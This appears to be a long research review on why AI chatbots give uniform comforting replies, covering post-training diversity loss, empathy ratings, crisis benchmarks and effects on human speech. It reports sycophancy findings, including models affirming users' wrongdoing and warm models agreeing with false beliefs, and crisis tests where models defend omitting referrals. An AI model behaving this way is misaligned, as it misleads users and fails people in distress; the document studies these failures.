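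The first two rows aren't independent, though. The developers started the Instruct line's fine-tuning from the Think model after its diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base level. Training on the broader examples raised it to 62%. The same method therefore reduced diversity with one set of examples and increased it with another. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that fine-tuning doesn't inherently reduce diversity, and that the direction of its effect depends on the model and the data.

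Fine-tuning minimises forward KL, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so it tends to spread a model's answers over all the main kinds in its training examples. It can still produce narrow replies if two similar teachers wrote the examples, because there aren't many kinds to cover.

Preference tuning also appears to account for more of the loss in the Instruct line than in the Think line. In the Instruct line, it removed 23 of the remaining 62 points of diversity, or 37%. In the Think line, much less diversity was left to remove by that stage. Both lines ended with about a third of the base model's diversity, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affected the timing of the loss more than its final size.

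Preference tuning may have caused some of the loss of variety indirectly. The teacher models had already been through their own post-training. If that made their answers uniform, Olmo 3 copied the uniformity during fine-tuning, and it is counted in the table as a loss from fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues' design can't separate uniformity copied from the teachers from uniformity caused by fine-tuning itself.

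The RL-Zero result suggests that maximising reward doesn't inevitably destroy variety. These models were trained with no KL penalty and still kept 93% of the base model's diversity. However, their rewards came from automatic checks, such as whether a maths answer was right, and the models remained much less accurate than the others. Rewards based on what raters like could have a different effect.

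*Verbalized Sampling* reports a similar overall loss in a larger model, Tulu 3 70B. The model's diversity score fell by about three quarters, from 22.5% for the base model to 5.3% after preference tuning. Fine-tuning and preference tuning both contributed to the drop.

### More words, fewer meanings

Olmo 3's range of meanings shrank during training, but its vocabulary did not. In story writing, the vocabulary score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while the average embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of different stories among 16 attempts dropped from 6.9 to about 2.6.

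Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that trained models express the same content in different words. Comforting replies could do the same, restating each problem in different words.

Some of the variety lost in training was undesirable. Base models can wander off the subject or get stuck repeating a phrase, which would raise the distance between stories and lower the vocabulary score. GPT-4.1 mini rated the trained models' stories above the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

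On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured how much of the narrowing remained after excluding wrong answers. The share ranged from less than 10% on one programming test, to 57% to 64% on maths, to 83% on a test of following instructions. No one can sort comforting replies into right and wrong so easily, so there is no equivalent figure for how much of their lost variety was bad comfort.

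The task closest to comforting someone was PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics. The Think line lost 78% of its diversity there, more than its average across tasks. Karouzos and colleagues also used a program to check whether the models' answers contradicted one another. The Think models' answers still often did, which could reflect a real range of views or inconsistency. The Instruct models' answers mostly stopped contradicting one another, which suggests that their positions narrowed as well as their phrasing.

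### When reassurance appears

Kumar and colleagues tested comforting replies more directly. They gave Olmo 3's base model and the Instruct versions 1,652 descriptions of personal problems and counted how many replies used the Healer persona, which reassures the person and supports their own choices.

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Healer replies |
|---|---|
| Base model | 26.9% |
| After fine-tuning | 70.2% |
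| After preference tuning | 78.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0% |

Fine-tuning added 43 percentage points, preference tuning added 8, and reinforcement learning took away 4, for a net rise of 47 between the first version and the last. If raters' taste for reassurance were the whole explanation, most of the rise should have come from preference tuning.

The jump after fine-tuning may come partly from the model learning to answer at all. A base model may continue the person's post instead of answering it, and the judge has to assign a persona to that text too. Healer replies also require some skill, because they must connect the advice to the person's situation. A model that gets better at giving advice could therefore produce more of them without having a stronger bias toward reassurance.

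The share of Healers rose according to all three judges used by Kumar and colleagues. The range of personas narrowed only according to GPT-5.4-nano, the judge that produced the figures in the table. So there is stronger evidence that the model being judged moved towards reassurance than that it lost variety.

Olmo 3's replies are also much less uniform than those of the closed models. Its final version had an effective number of 2.33 personas, whereas GPT-5.1, on a different set of posts, had barely more than one. Some of that gap may reflect ability, since a small model can attempt a Healer reply and fail to produce one. But Olmo 3's training can't fully explain why GPT-5.1 reassures people so much more consistently.

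### What one-sided examples do

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that comparing finished versions of a model can't prove which part of its training caused a change. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, come closer with an experiment. They trained models to favour only one side on questions about everyday decisions where people with different values reasonably disagree, such as whether to put personal freedom or the group first.

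The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each side of six such disagreements, for 12 training runs per model. Early in the first pass through the examples, the models were already choosing the trained side on nearly all held-out questions, even when the original model had leaned the other way. Preference tuning of GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 also moved those models towards the trained side.

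The effect spread beyond the training questions. Training left out every question about work and family, yet the models took the trained side on those subjects too. They also increasingly took it when they answered in their own words, although the training questions were all multiple choice. Something similar could happen with comfort. If the example replies to people in grief always begin with validation, a model might also begin that way with someone who has a problem with their landlord.

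One-sided training also made the models worse at taking the other side on request. At first, they could argue for either side when instructed. As training went on, they more often gave the trained answer regardless of the instruction, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested side. Dierking and colleagues restored much of this ability with further training while keeping most of the new default, so narrowing a model's default answers doesn't have to narrow the range it can give on request.

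The experiment pushed the models much harder in one direction than ordinary training is likely to, because its examples never showed the other side. A developer's data on comfort presumably contain at least some blunt or purely practical replies. The experiment shows that fine-tuning alone can produce a uniform default, but not how one-sided the data behind any popular chatbot are.

### How much of this carries over to comfort?

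The only direct evidence on comforting replies is Kumar and colleagues' figures for one small model. The other experiments used general requests or questions about values, so the rest of the explanation depends on how well their results transfer to requests for comfort.

Part of this explanation applies readily to supportive replies because it concerns how developers collect preferences. A rater who compares two replies to the woman with the guilty conscience never sees what the model wrote to the student or to the man with the silent friend. An opening that sounds warm the first time and mechanical the tenth therefore earns its full reward each time. Kumar and colleagues add that people judge advice by what it does for them over time, whereas raters judge it as soon as they have read it. Both practices probably favour quick, reliable reassurance, but none of these studies tested whether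 raters would choose differently after reading twenty replies in a row.

The human baseline makes the mathematical account more plausible. Suppose a reference model used the template's opening as often as the hired writers did, in 61% of replies. At β = 0.1, training would raise that to about 90%, the finished models' rate, if just 54% of raters preferred that opening. Raters wouldn't need to strongly prefer the template, or even to be aware of it.

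Typicality bias explains the template less well. If the base model learned what a typical reply looks like from online forums, training should have favored personal stories, yet the models in the template study told none. Raters may dislike a chatbot inventing personal stories, the example replies may contain none, or developers may forbid them as dishonest. Any of these would have to outweigh the preference for familiar replies.

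Developers may also intend some of the sameness. If a company's written principles favour acknowledging a person's feelings before giving advice, a grader applying them will score replies in that order higher in every conversation. Anthropic publishes the principles that its graders apply, but the companies behind the most popular chatbots do not publish most of their example replies, instructions to raters or training settings, so a value of β from the research literature may be far from the one they use.

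Researchers could settle part of the question with Olmo 3, because every stage of its training is public. They could collect comforting replies from the version at each stage and label the tactics, as Gueorguieva and colleagues did for finished models. If the template already appears after fine-tuning, the example replies are its most likely source. If it becomes common only after preference tuning, the raters' slight majorities would be a better explanation.

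## Do people like these replies, and do they help?

People usually rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones when they aren't told which is which. There is much less evidence that the replies help. In experiments on personal conflicts, people preferred replies that left them less willing to reconcile.

### High marks for empathy

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how people perceive empathy from AI and from humans. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that all 19 effect sizes in its analysis favoured AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen AI reply would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

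The gap was larger in healthcare. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found that AI did better in 13 of 15 studies, while human replies did better in the other two, both on dermatology. The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. But only one of the 15 studies dealt with requests for mental health support, and most of the others covered medical questions, so Ong and colleagues' smaller figure is probably a better guide for replies meant to comfort.

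Some of the advantage of AI replies may come from their length. In a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, health professionals rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to patients as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of physicians' answers. According to Quartz, the median ChatGPT answer was 211 words long, while the median physician answer was 52.

Length can't explain every result, though. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, replies from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 averaged 147 and 166 words, much shorter than the hired writers' replies. Raters still found the models more empathic, with average scores of 4.14 and 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the writers. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that people like the template itself. That is plausible, since the template puts understanding before advice, but average ratings can't separate its effect from that of fluent, tidy prose.

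### What changes when people know

People rate replies lower when they believe AI wrote them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote replies to the participants' own emotional situations, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Compared with participants who thought the replies came from AI, this group found them more empathic and supportive and felt better after reading them. Participants who suspected that a supposedly human writer had used AI also gave lower ratings.

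The penalty applied mainly to replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. A chatbot's "I'm so sorry" may therefore lose more value than its summary of the problem or its suggestions.

People who open a chatbot know that an AI is replying, so blind comparisons leave out a penalty that applies to nearly every real user. A 2024 study described in Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Empathy* found a weaker penalty among people who felt positive about AI, so it may be smaller for those who choose to confide in a chatbot. However, Ong and colleagues conclude that people still prefer human empathy, sometimes even when they have to wait for it.

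### What a rating leaves out

Most raters judge supportive replies to someone else's message. In all 15 of Howcroft and colleagues' studies, the raters were observers, such as doctors, students or people standing in for patients. Fourteen of the studies used untested measures of empathy, often a single question. Observers can tell whether a reply sounds caring, but not whether it would have calmed the person who wrote the message.

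Raters also usually see just one reply. According to a *Teaching* column in APS Observer on Ong and colleagues' review, many existing studies are short and barely resemble a long relationship. Zhan and colleagues tentatively link repeated tactics to less willingness to return, which suggests the appeal of these replies could fade.

There is less evidence on how people feel afterwards. The study in Neuroscience News linked AI replies to more hope and less distress, which is a benefit even if it is brief. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a clinical trial in which a chatbot built for therapy appeared to reduce symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. But a treatment programme involves much more than comforting replies, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT's usual way of replying helps people recover.

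Research on human therapy gives some reason to doubt that one good reply is enough. Quartz cites an analysis of 295 studies, covering more than 30,000 patients, in which the bond between therapist and patient was one of the most consistent predictors of whether treatment worked. That bond develops over many sessions, through misunderstandings and corrections that ratings of a single message don't measure.

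How often chatbots cause harm is just as uncertain. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a commentary, describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers that listed 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots. The reviewers said it remains unclear how often problems such as sycophancy occur and how much they affect users.

### The case for one good standard

A defender of these replies could argue that their uniformity is useful. The student who has failed his exam twice may be awake at 2 a.m. with nobody to call. A familiar reply that acknowledges his disappointment and suggests talking to his tutor is better than silence, and it doesn't matter to him that a million other people have received something similar.

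Uniform replies might also be fairer. People give more sympathy to some groups than to others, and they get tired of giving it. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues argue in *In praise of empathic AI* that AI can express empathy without the biases that affect humans. A man whose friends find him tedious would get as much patience from an AI as someone charming would.

Two replies can use the same tactics in the same order and still differ in how seriously they treat the seeker's account. *Talk, Listen, Connect* (2024) cites studies in which AI agents expressed empathy unevenly towards different demographic groups.

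The case for uniform replies is strongest in a crisis. When someone mentions suicide, few people would want a supporter to improvise for the sake of variety. Crisis counsellors learn what to ask and when to involve someone else, and a model could apply the same lessons every time.

Models seem to know a lot about how to respond to suicidal thoughts. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) reports that ChatGPT scored close to master's-level counsellors and doctoral students in clinical psychology. Claude's score was higher than those from studies of psychiatrists and other mental health professionals. However, the test measured whether models could pick out a good response, which is easier than giving one unprompted.

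### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to help, according to research reported in TIME in October (Nix, 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern that month and showed why it occurs.

Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they listed what a good reply should do, such as naming a suitable crisis service, and rated how much each item mattered. Rein and colleagues gave the conversations to 25 models, and three AI judges checked the final replies against the lists.

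When a model met every requirement for recognising a crisis, it still missed at least one requirement about resources 35.3% of the time. Most of these failures were incomplete or generic referrals. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with such failures and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, although only 82% did so in the final reply. Combining these figures suggests that about 6% of recognised crises ended with a reply that offered no route to human help, and that in about 2% the model never offered one.

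Missing a referral in even 2% of cases is serious because so many people discuss suicide with chatbots. Models also varied widely around the average. The strongest missed a resource requirement in 15.9% of the crises it recognised, and the weakest in 69.6%.

Overall scores ranged from 41.2% to 88.4% of the weighted requirements, so whether replies meet the minimum standard depends heavily on which chatbot someone uses. Most models treated minors and adults similarly. The average score was 70.7% with users under 18 and 71.0% with adults, and only two of the 25 models had a significant age gap. The benchmark tested no other demographic differences.

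The models were more reliable at sounding kind than at intervening:

| What the reply should do | Median model's score |
|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% |
| Engage with compassion | 85.2% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% |
| Give resources the person can use | 70.3% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% |

The scores also barely rose with urgency, from 70.0% when the person was planning to harm themselves to 71.9% when they were acting on the plan. So models are least consistent in the parts of a crisis reply that most need a fixed standard.

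Lack of knowledge explains little of this. Rein and colleagues showed models their own reply next to one that met a requirement theirs had missed. The models could usually identify the reply that met the requirement when told what it was, but they usually preferred their own when asked only which message was better to send. They sometimes argued that leaving out resources was right, which may occasionally be true, since a list of phone numbers can feel dismissive.

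The benchmark's human baseline is weak because the clinicians wrote their example answers, which scored 98.7%, with the requirements in view. A counsellor who saw only the message would probably miss some requirements too, and a friend would miss more. Longer replies tended to score higher, and a rough adjustment for length moved the top model down to seventh place.

Adding a standard referral doesn't by itself make a reply safe. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). But a single reply might urge someone to seek support and then help them write a farewell note, and a check for the hotline number would pass that reply.

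OpenAI has also tried a safeguard outside the reply, letting users name a trusted person for ChatGPT to contact if they are in distress. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone in crisis may struggle to set it up.

### When one pattern fits badly

The main argument against a uniform reply is that people need different things. If a student needs encouragement and a man whose oldest friend has gone silent needs someone to ask what he said the last time they met, a supporter who treats them alike will fail one of them.

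A more varied supporter would not necessarily do better. Suppose 80% of seekers need reassurance and 20% need a challenge. A chatbot that always reassures gets 80% of cases right. A friend who reassures 80% of people and challenges 20%, but chooses them at random, gets 68% right (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Variety helps only if the supporter can tell who needs what, and this friend would have to judge correctly more than 80% of the time to beat the chatbot.

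The calculation changes if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose reassuring someone who needed a challenge does five times as much harm as challenging someone who needed reassurance. Reassuring all of 100 people, 20 of whom needed a challenge, then does 100 units of harm (20 × 5). Tossing a coin to decide each reply does 90, because on average 40 people are wrongly challenged and 10 are wrongly reassured (40 × 1 + 10 × 5). The case against the template therefore depends largely on how much harm misplaced reassurance does.

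Praising someone's strength could be harmful if they have an eating disorder and the model misses it, because the model could end up praising them for starving. Mpathic tested chatbots on conversations in which the signs of a disorder looked like dieting, discipline or fitness. The models missed subtle but critical clues and did worse than they did with explicit suicide risk, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

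Warmth can also mislead people about what is comforting them, so a reply that comforts one person could confuse another. In *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci (2026) imagine a person with cognitive impairment who tells a chatbot that it sounds like their daughter and asks it to come and sit with them. In its warm reply, GPT-5.2 explained that it wasn't the daughter but offered to "stay here" while the person called someone. In its plain reply, it said that it was a computer assistant. Branch and Covaci argue that such a person may take in the warmth but not the correction, so the plain reply may be kinder. They didn't test either reply on users.

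### What misplaced reassurance does

The best evidence of harm comes from research on sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one example reported by The Decoder, a person asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top Reddit comment said visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

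Three experiments with 2,405 participants in total tested how this kind of agreement affects people. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes two of them. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict described on Reddit, where most users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and read an AI reply that either affirmed or questioned the writer's behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

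| Effect of the sycophantic model, on a seven-point scale | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologising, putting the situation right or changing one's behaviour. The smaller effects in the second experiment are more informative, because those participants knew the other person and had their own view of the quarrel. An effect of half a point is modest, but it came from a single conversation.

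Participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again. So high ratings can't show that a reply helped, at least in a conflict where the seeker has something to apologise for.

Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. Their experiments also compared one kind of AI reply with another, so part of the difference may come from the critical model making people more conciliatory than they would have been without advice.

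The template doesn't require this kind of agreement. A reply can validate a feeling ("It makes sense that you were angry") without endorsing an action ("You were right to walk out"), and then ask how the other person saw it. In the imagined conflicts, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded human or machine-like, and the effects of sycophancy held in both styles. The damage seems to come more from what the model endorses than from how friendly it sounds. The sycophantic model in the live experiment was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may partly explain why people became less willing to make up.

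### Does warmth lead to agreement?

Warmth and agreement may be hard to separate in practice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer without changing their meaning, then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites. The rewrites added expressions of empathy, validating language and informal wording, so training on them pushed the models towards much of the template.

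The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On these plain questions, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, which is below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model replies with sympathy and agreement.

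Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and most were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate. The warm replies were shorter, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. Instructing a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training it to be warm.

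The questions were factual, and none of the five models is current, so the size of the effect may not carry over to today's chatbots. The paper also reports early signs that warm models affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. People often seek comfort and facts in the same message. The woman who has moved her father into a care home might say how guilty she feels and then ask whether he can stop taking one of his tablets. If the model becomes less accurate when she sounds sad, she is more likely to get a wrong answer when she is least likely to check it.

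The trade-off may be avoidable. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. Anthropic has made progress in reducing Claude's excessive agreement about relationships, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem by training against it.

### Whose idea of comfort?

A uniform reply may suit some people badly because of their culture rather than what has happened to them. Branch and Covaci cite research that found most language models use an English, "low-context" style of empathy, unlike the "high-context" style common in Chinese conversation. A low-context supporter puts understanding and concern into words, while a high-context supporter leaves more for the other person to infer, and might invite the man with the silent friend to dinner without mentioning the friend. Someone used to high-context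 support could find a careful restatement of their troubles intrusive or embarrassing.

This worry is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence that people in other cultures like the template less. APS Observer's column notes that many studies of AI empathy leave out influences such as culture. Howcroft and colleagues' review offers weak evidence against the worry. Four of its studies used questions from China and one used questions from Singapore, and in all five, raters found at least one AI model more empathic than the human professionals. In the Chinese study on autism, raters found GPT-4 more empathic than the doctors, while ERNIE Bot, a Chinese model, did not differ significantly from them. But the raters were again observers, and people may want a different manner from a doctor than from someone they confide in.

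Culture also affects how to judge a reply that seems too agreeable. Cheng and colleagues note in their preprint that their human answers probably reflect American norms. Blunt criticism of a daughter who has argued with her mother might be usefully honest in one family and very rude in another. The crisis results are also local, because Rein and colleagues wrote their resource requirements around US services and tested only English. A model that scores well could still give someone in Manila a number that doesn't work there.

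## Does the template spread to how people comfort one another?

There is no good evidence yet that people have begun to use the template to comfort one another. They do pick up words from chatbots, and three weeks of affirming replies can leave them slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people. But no study has followed how friends comfort each other over months or years of chatbot use.

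Suppose a woman who takes her troubles to a chatbot is a neighbour of the man whose oldest friend has stopped answering him. The template could reach him through her in three ways, and each needs different evidence.

| Route | What might happen | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing words | She tells him "it makes sense that you feel hurt", a phrase the chatbot often used with her | People randomly assigned to a chatbot use more of its phrases later, when they comfort someone without its help |
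| Learning the manner | She restates his trouble, validates his feelings and then gives advice, all in her own words | The tactics in people's own messages, and their order, move towards the template |
| Changing expectations | He uses a chatbot too, and feels let down when she simply invites him to dinner | Users come to want the template from friends, and friends adapt to provide it |

This would count as homogenization only if messages from different people also became more alike and the neighbour wrote her message herself. If she pastes in a chatbot's reply, the man still receives the template, but she may have learned nothing from it.

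### Words that outlast the chat

Unscripted speech is useful evidence because nobody can paste text into it. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 mostly spontaneous podcast episodes, and their data now run to April 2026. They studied words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. To estimate how often people would have said these words without ChatGPT, they tracked other words that it doesn't overuse but whose use had followed a similar trend before its release.

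In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than expected 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts. There was no clear rise in sports podcasts or in a sample of all categories. The word then fell below its expected level, after people had come to associate it with AI and newer OpenAI models had mostly stopped using it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected.

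Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

People pick up words from human partners about as much as from chatbots, so a chatbot may influence someone's wording no more than a friend does, though it talks to far more people. Neither result concerns comfort, however, and people might start avoiding "it makes sense that you feel" if it came to sound like a chatbot, as seems to have happened with "delve".

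Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that such borrowing reinforces itself. Models tend to produce common phrasing, users pick it up, and other people, including some who never use a chatbot, then read it in the users' writing. The argument also appeared as an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026, as Grimmett reports for the University of Southern California.

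The review's evidence is stronger for changes in text than for changes in people's own language. It cites falling stylistic variety on Reddit and in scientific writing, but AI editing would produce the same fall even if people's own style hadn't changed. For the claim that AI style spreads to people who merely read it, the review cites work from 2014, well before ChatGPT. A simulation by Yakura and colleagues shows how this could happen, since a word favoured by one very well-connected speaker spreads much further than the same word from an ordinary speaker. But the simulation assumes that people copy those they talk to, so it can't show how much they do.

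### What stays in people's advice

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes an experiment on personal advice, which is closer to comfort. In it, 200 US adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. One poster had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where his partner was happy. Another wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third was about to move two hours away from a younger sibling he cared for.

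Everyone wrote their first and third pieces of advice without AI. Before the second, 150 participants talked for up to ten minutes with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. After each piece of advice, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values.

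The researchers compared each participant's second piece of advice with the participant's own chat and with someone else's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. The percentage of the advice's content words that also appeared in the chat was 5 to 7 points higher for the participant's own chat. The advice was also closer in meaning to that chat, with embedding similarity 0.02 to 0.03 higher. Participants did little copying, since the longest run of shared content words averaged about one and a half words.

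Some of the overlap may have started with the participants, since models often restate what people tell them. Someone who mentioned the partner's feelings in the chat and again in the advice would seem to have kept the model's words, even if the idea had been their own. Rahman and colleagues also measured the overlap only in advice written right after the chat, so it isn't clear whether participants still used any of the words when they advised on the next dilemma.

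The questionnaire picked up a different effect. Participants rated how much they resembled people with various values, on a six-point scale. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating, to show which values mattered more to them than others, and then calculated:

`personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10`

Openness covers independence and new experiences, self-enhancement covers achievement and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. Each multiplier is the number of questions on that category.

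Personal focus rose by 0.43 points after a chat with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, relative to the group that read the summary (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the rise came from self-enhancement, while people's unadjusted ratings of concern for others hardly changed. By the next task, the differences between the groups had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant.

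People who chatted also spent nearly four minutes longer on that stage than those who read the summary. The extra thinking time may account for part of the shift.

### Moving together without becoming alike

Homogenization means that the differences between people shrink, and a group's average can change without that happening. Suppose three people have personal-focus scores of −1, 0 and 1, and a chat raises each score by 0.4. The new scores are −0.6, 0.4 and 1.4, so the average has risen but the gaps are the same. If the scores had instead become 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the average would have risen by the same amount, but the gaps would have shrunk by more than half.

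The same can happen with advice. Three friends of the man with the silent friend might each give a little more weight to his own needs but still give him different advice, with one telling him to write again, another to go round, and the third to let it rest.

Rahman and colleagues did not detect convergence in the advice. In a two-dimensional map of all the advice from the second task, which dilemma the advice addressed explained 81% of the variation, while whether people had chatted with a model, and which one, explained 0.6%. But each group had only about 17 people per dilemma, so the study could have missed a small effect.

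One result did look like convergence, in that value profiles were more alike in the chat groups than in the comparison group by the third task. People still differed as much over which values they put first, but they differed less in how strongly they ranked some above others. This pattern became clear only after the average shift had faded, and about half of the difference between the groups came from the comparison group becoming more varied. The result would need to be replicated before anyone could confidently attribute it to the chats.

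### Learning to comfort from an AI coach

The best evidence on whether people can learn a model's manner comes from an experiment designed to teach them. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people each hold three short text conversations with GPT-4o, which played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or a parent. Between conversations, some participants received feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos by a human expert, some did both, and the rest did neither.

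The coach, also GPT-4o, encouraged people to validate feelings, paraphrase and ask questions. It discouraged them from giving unsolicited advice, dismissing feelings or turning the conversation to themselves. It therefore taught the template's opening but discouraged the advice that usually follows, and perhaps also the personal stories that distinguish human replies.

Expressed empathy rose by 0.98 standard deviations with the coach, 0.55 with the videos and 1.26 with both. GPT-4o also scored the conversations, so participants may partly have learned to say what it scores highly, though human raters tended to agree with its scores. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues estimate that people would prefer a coached conversation to an uncoached one about two-thirds of the time, but their fitted curve implies closer to 58%.

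To check for homogenization, the researchers compared each message with the most similar one that another participant in the same group had written in the same situation. They defined novelty as 1 minus that similarity. By the third conversation, compared with the group that had no training, novelty was 0.011 lower with the coach, 0.015 lower with the videos and 0.024 lower with both. Only the last two differences were statistically significant.

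These drops are small. Conversations in which AI models played the supporter scored about 0.19 for novelty, compared with 0.44 for randomly chosen human conversations. Even the largest drop is only about a tenth of that gap. The human conversations with the highest empathy scores were also less novel than average, at 0.35 to 0.38, so some similarity may come with comforting people well.

A version of the template's opening matched 12.5% of the human conversations, and it did not become steadily more common with coaching. This is reassuring, but the coach's warnings against advice may have lowered the figure. About a quarter of coached conversations reused at least three consecutive words from the coach's examples, such as "it sounds like", though many people would say that without coaching.

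The training took about 20 minutes, and participants comforted a chatbot playing a stranger in trouble. People can evidently learn how to comfort others from a model without adopting its whole manner. No one has tested what they learn from receiving its replies for years, with no coach to discourage advice.

### Does sympathy lose value when it takes no effort?

Participants' self-reported empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in how well they expressed it. So even without AI, skilful wording was a poor guide to how empathetic people considered themselves. It may become less reliable if anyone can produce it without effort.

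A kind message is evidence that the sender cares only if an indifferent person would be less likely to send it. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, measured this by asking people how likely a warm person (W) and a cold person (C) would be to write a given message:

`evidence of warmth = W / (W + C)`

If the likelihood of sending the message is rated 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one, the score is 0.8. If AI makes the message so easy to write that a cold person would be just as likely to send it, the score falls to 0.5, and the message no longer helps the reader tell the two apart.

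Participants read an apology from an imaginary friend, which scored 0.75 without a note and 0.50 with a note that AI had helped write it. In a second experiment, the note lowered ratings of the friend's warmth from 5.83 to 4.75 out of 7 for an apology, and from 5.59 to 4.76 for a thank-you. It made no significant difference when he boasted or blamed the participant. The note thus seems to weaken whatever impression a message would have made, good or bad. When asked why he had used AI, people mostly assumed that he needed help finding the words, and few took it as a sign of bad character.

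Khadpe and colleagues didn't test sympathy, but they cite an earlier study in which people who sent condolences seemed less warm if AI had helped write them. But in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), an AI label made no significant difference to how participants, mostly science and engineering students, judged a message's tone, clarity or intent. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (2025) also found that disclosing AI help did not change how much people trusted the writer.

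These results may be compatible, because someone can find a message clear, or trust its sender to cooperate, without taking it as proof of affection. The penalty is most likely to matter when a message is mainly meant to show that its sender cares.

The argument also oversimplifies perceived effort. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, people felt more heard when a reply seemed to take more effort, but they rated the AI replies as more effortful than the human ones. They may have judged effort by how detailed a reply was, or rated a reply higher on everything when they liked it.

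Friends rarely label messages written with AI. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023) reports an experiment in which 219 pairs of people messaged each other, with access to Google's suggested replies randomly given or withheld. Using the suggestions improved how people saw each other, although people viewed the use of AI negatively. The review *Human 2.0?* describes a trial in which AI suggestions helped people express more empathy towards support-seekers, especially people who had found this difficult.

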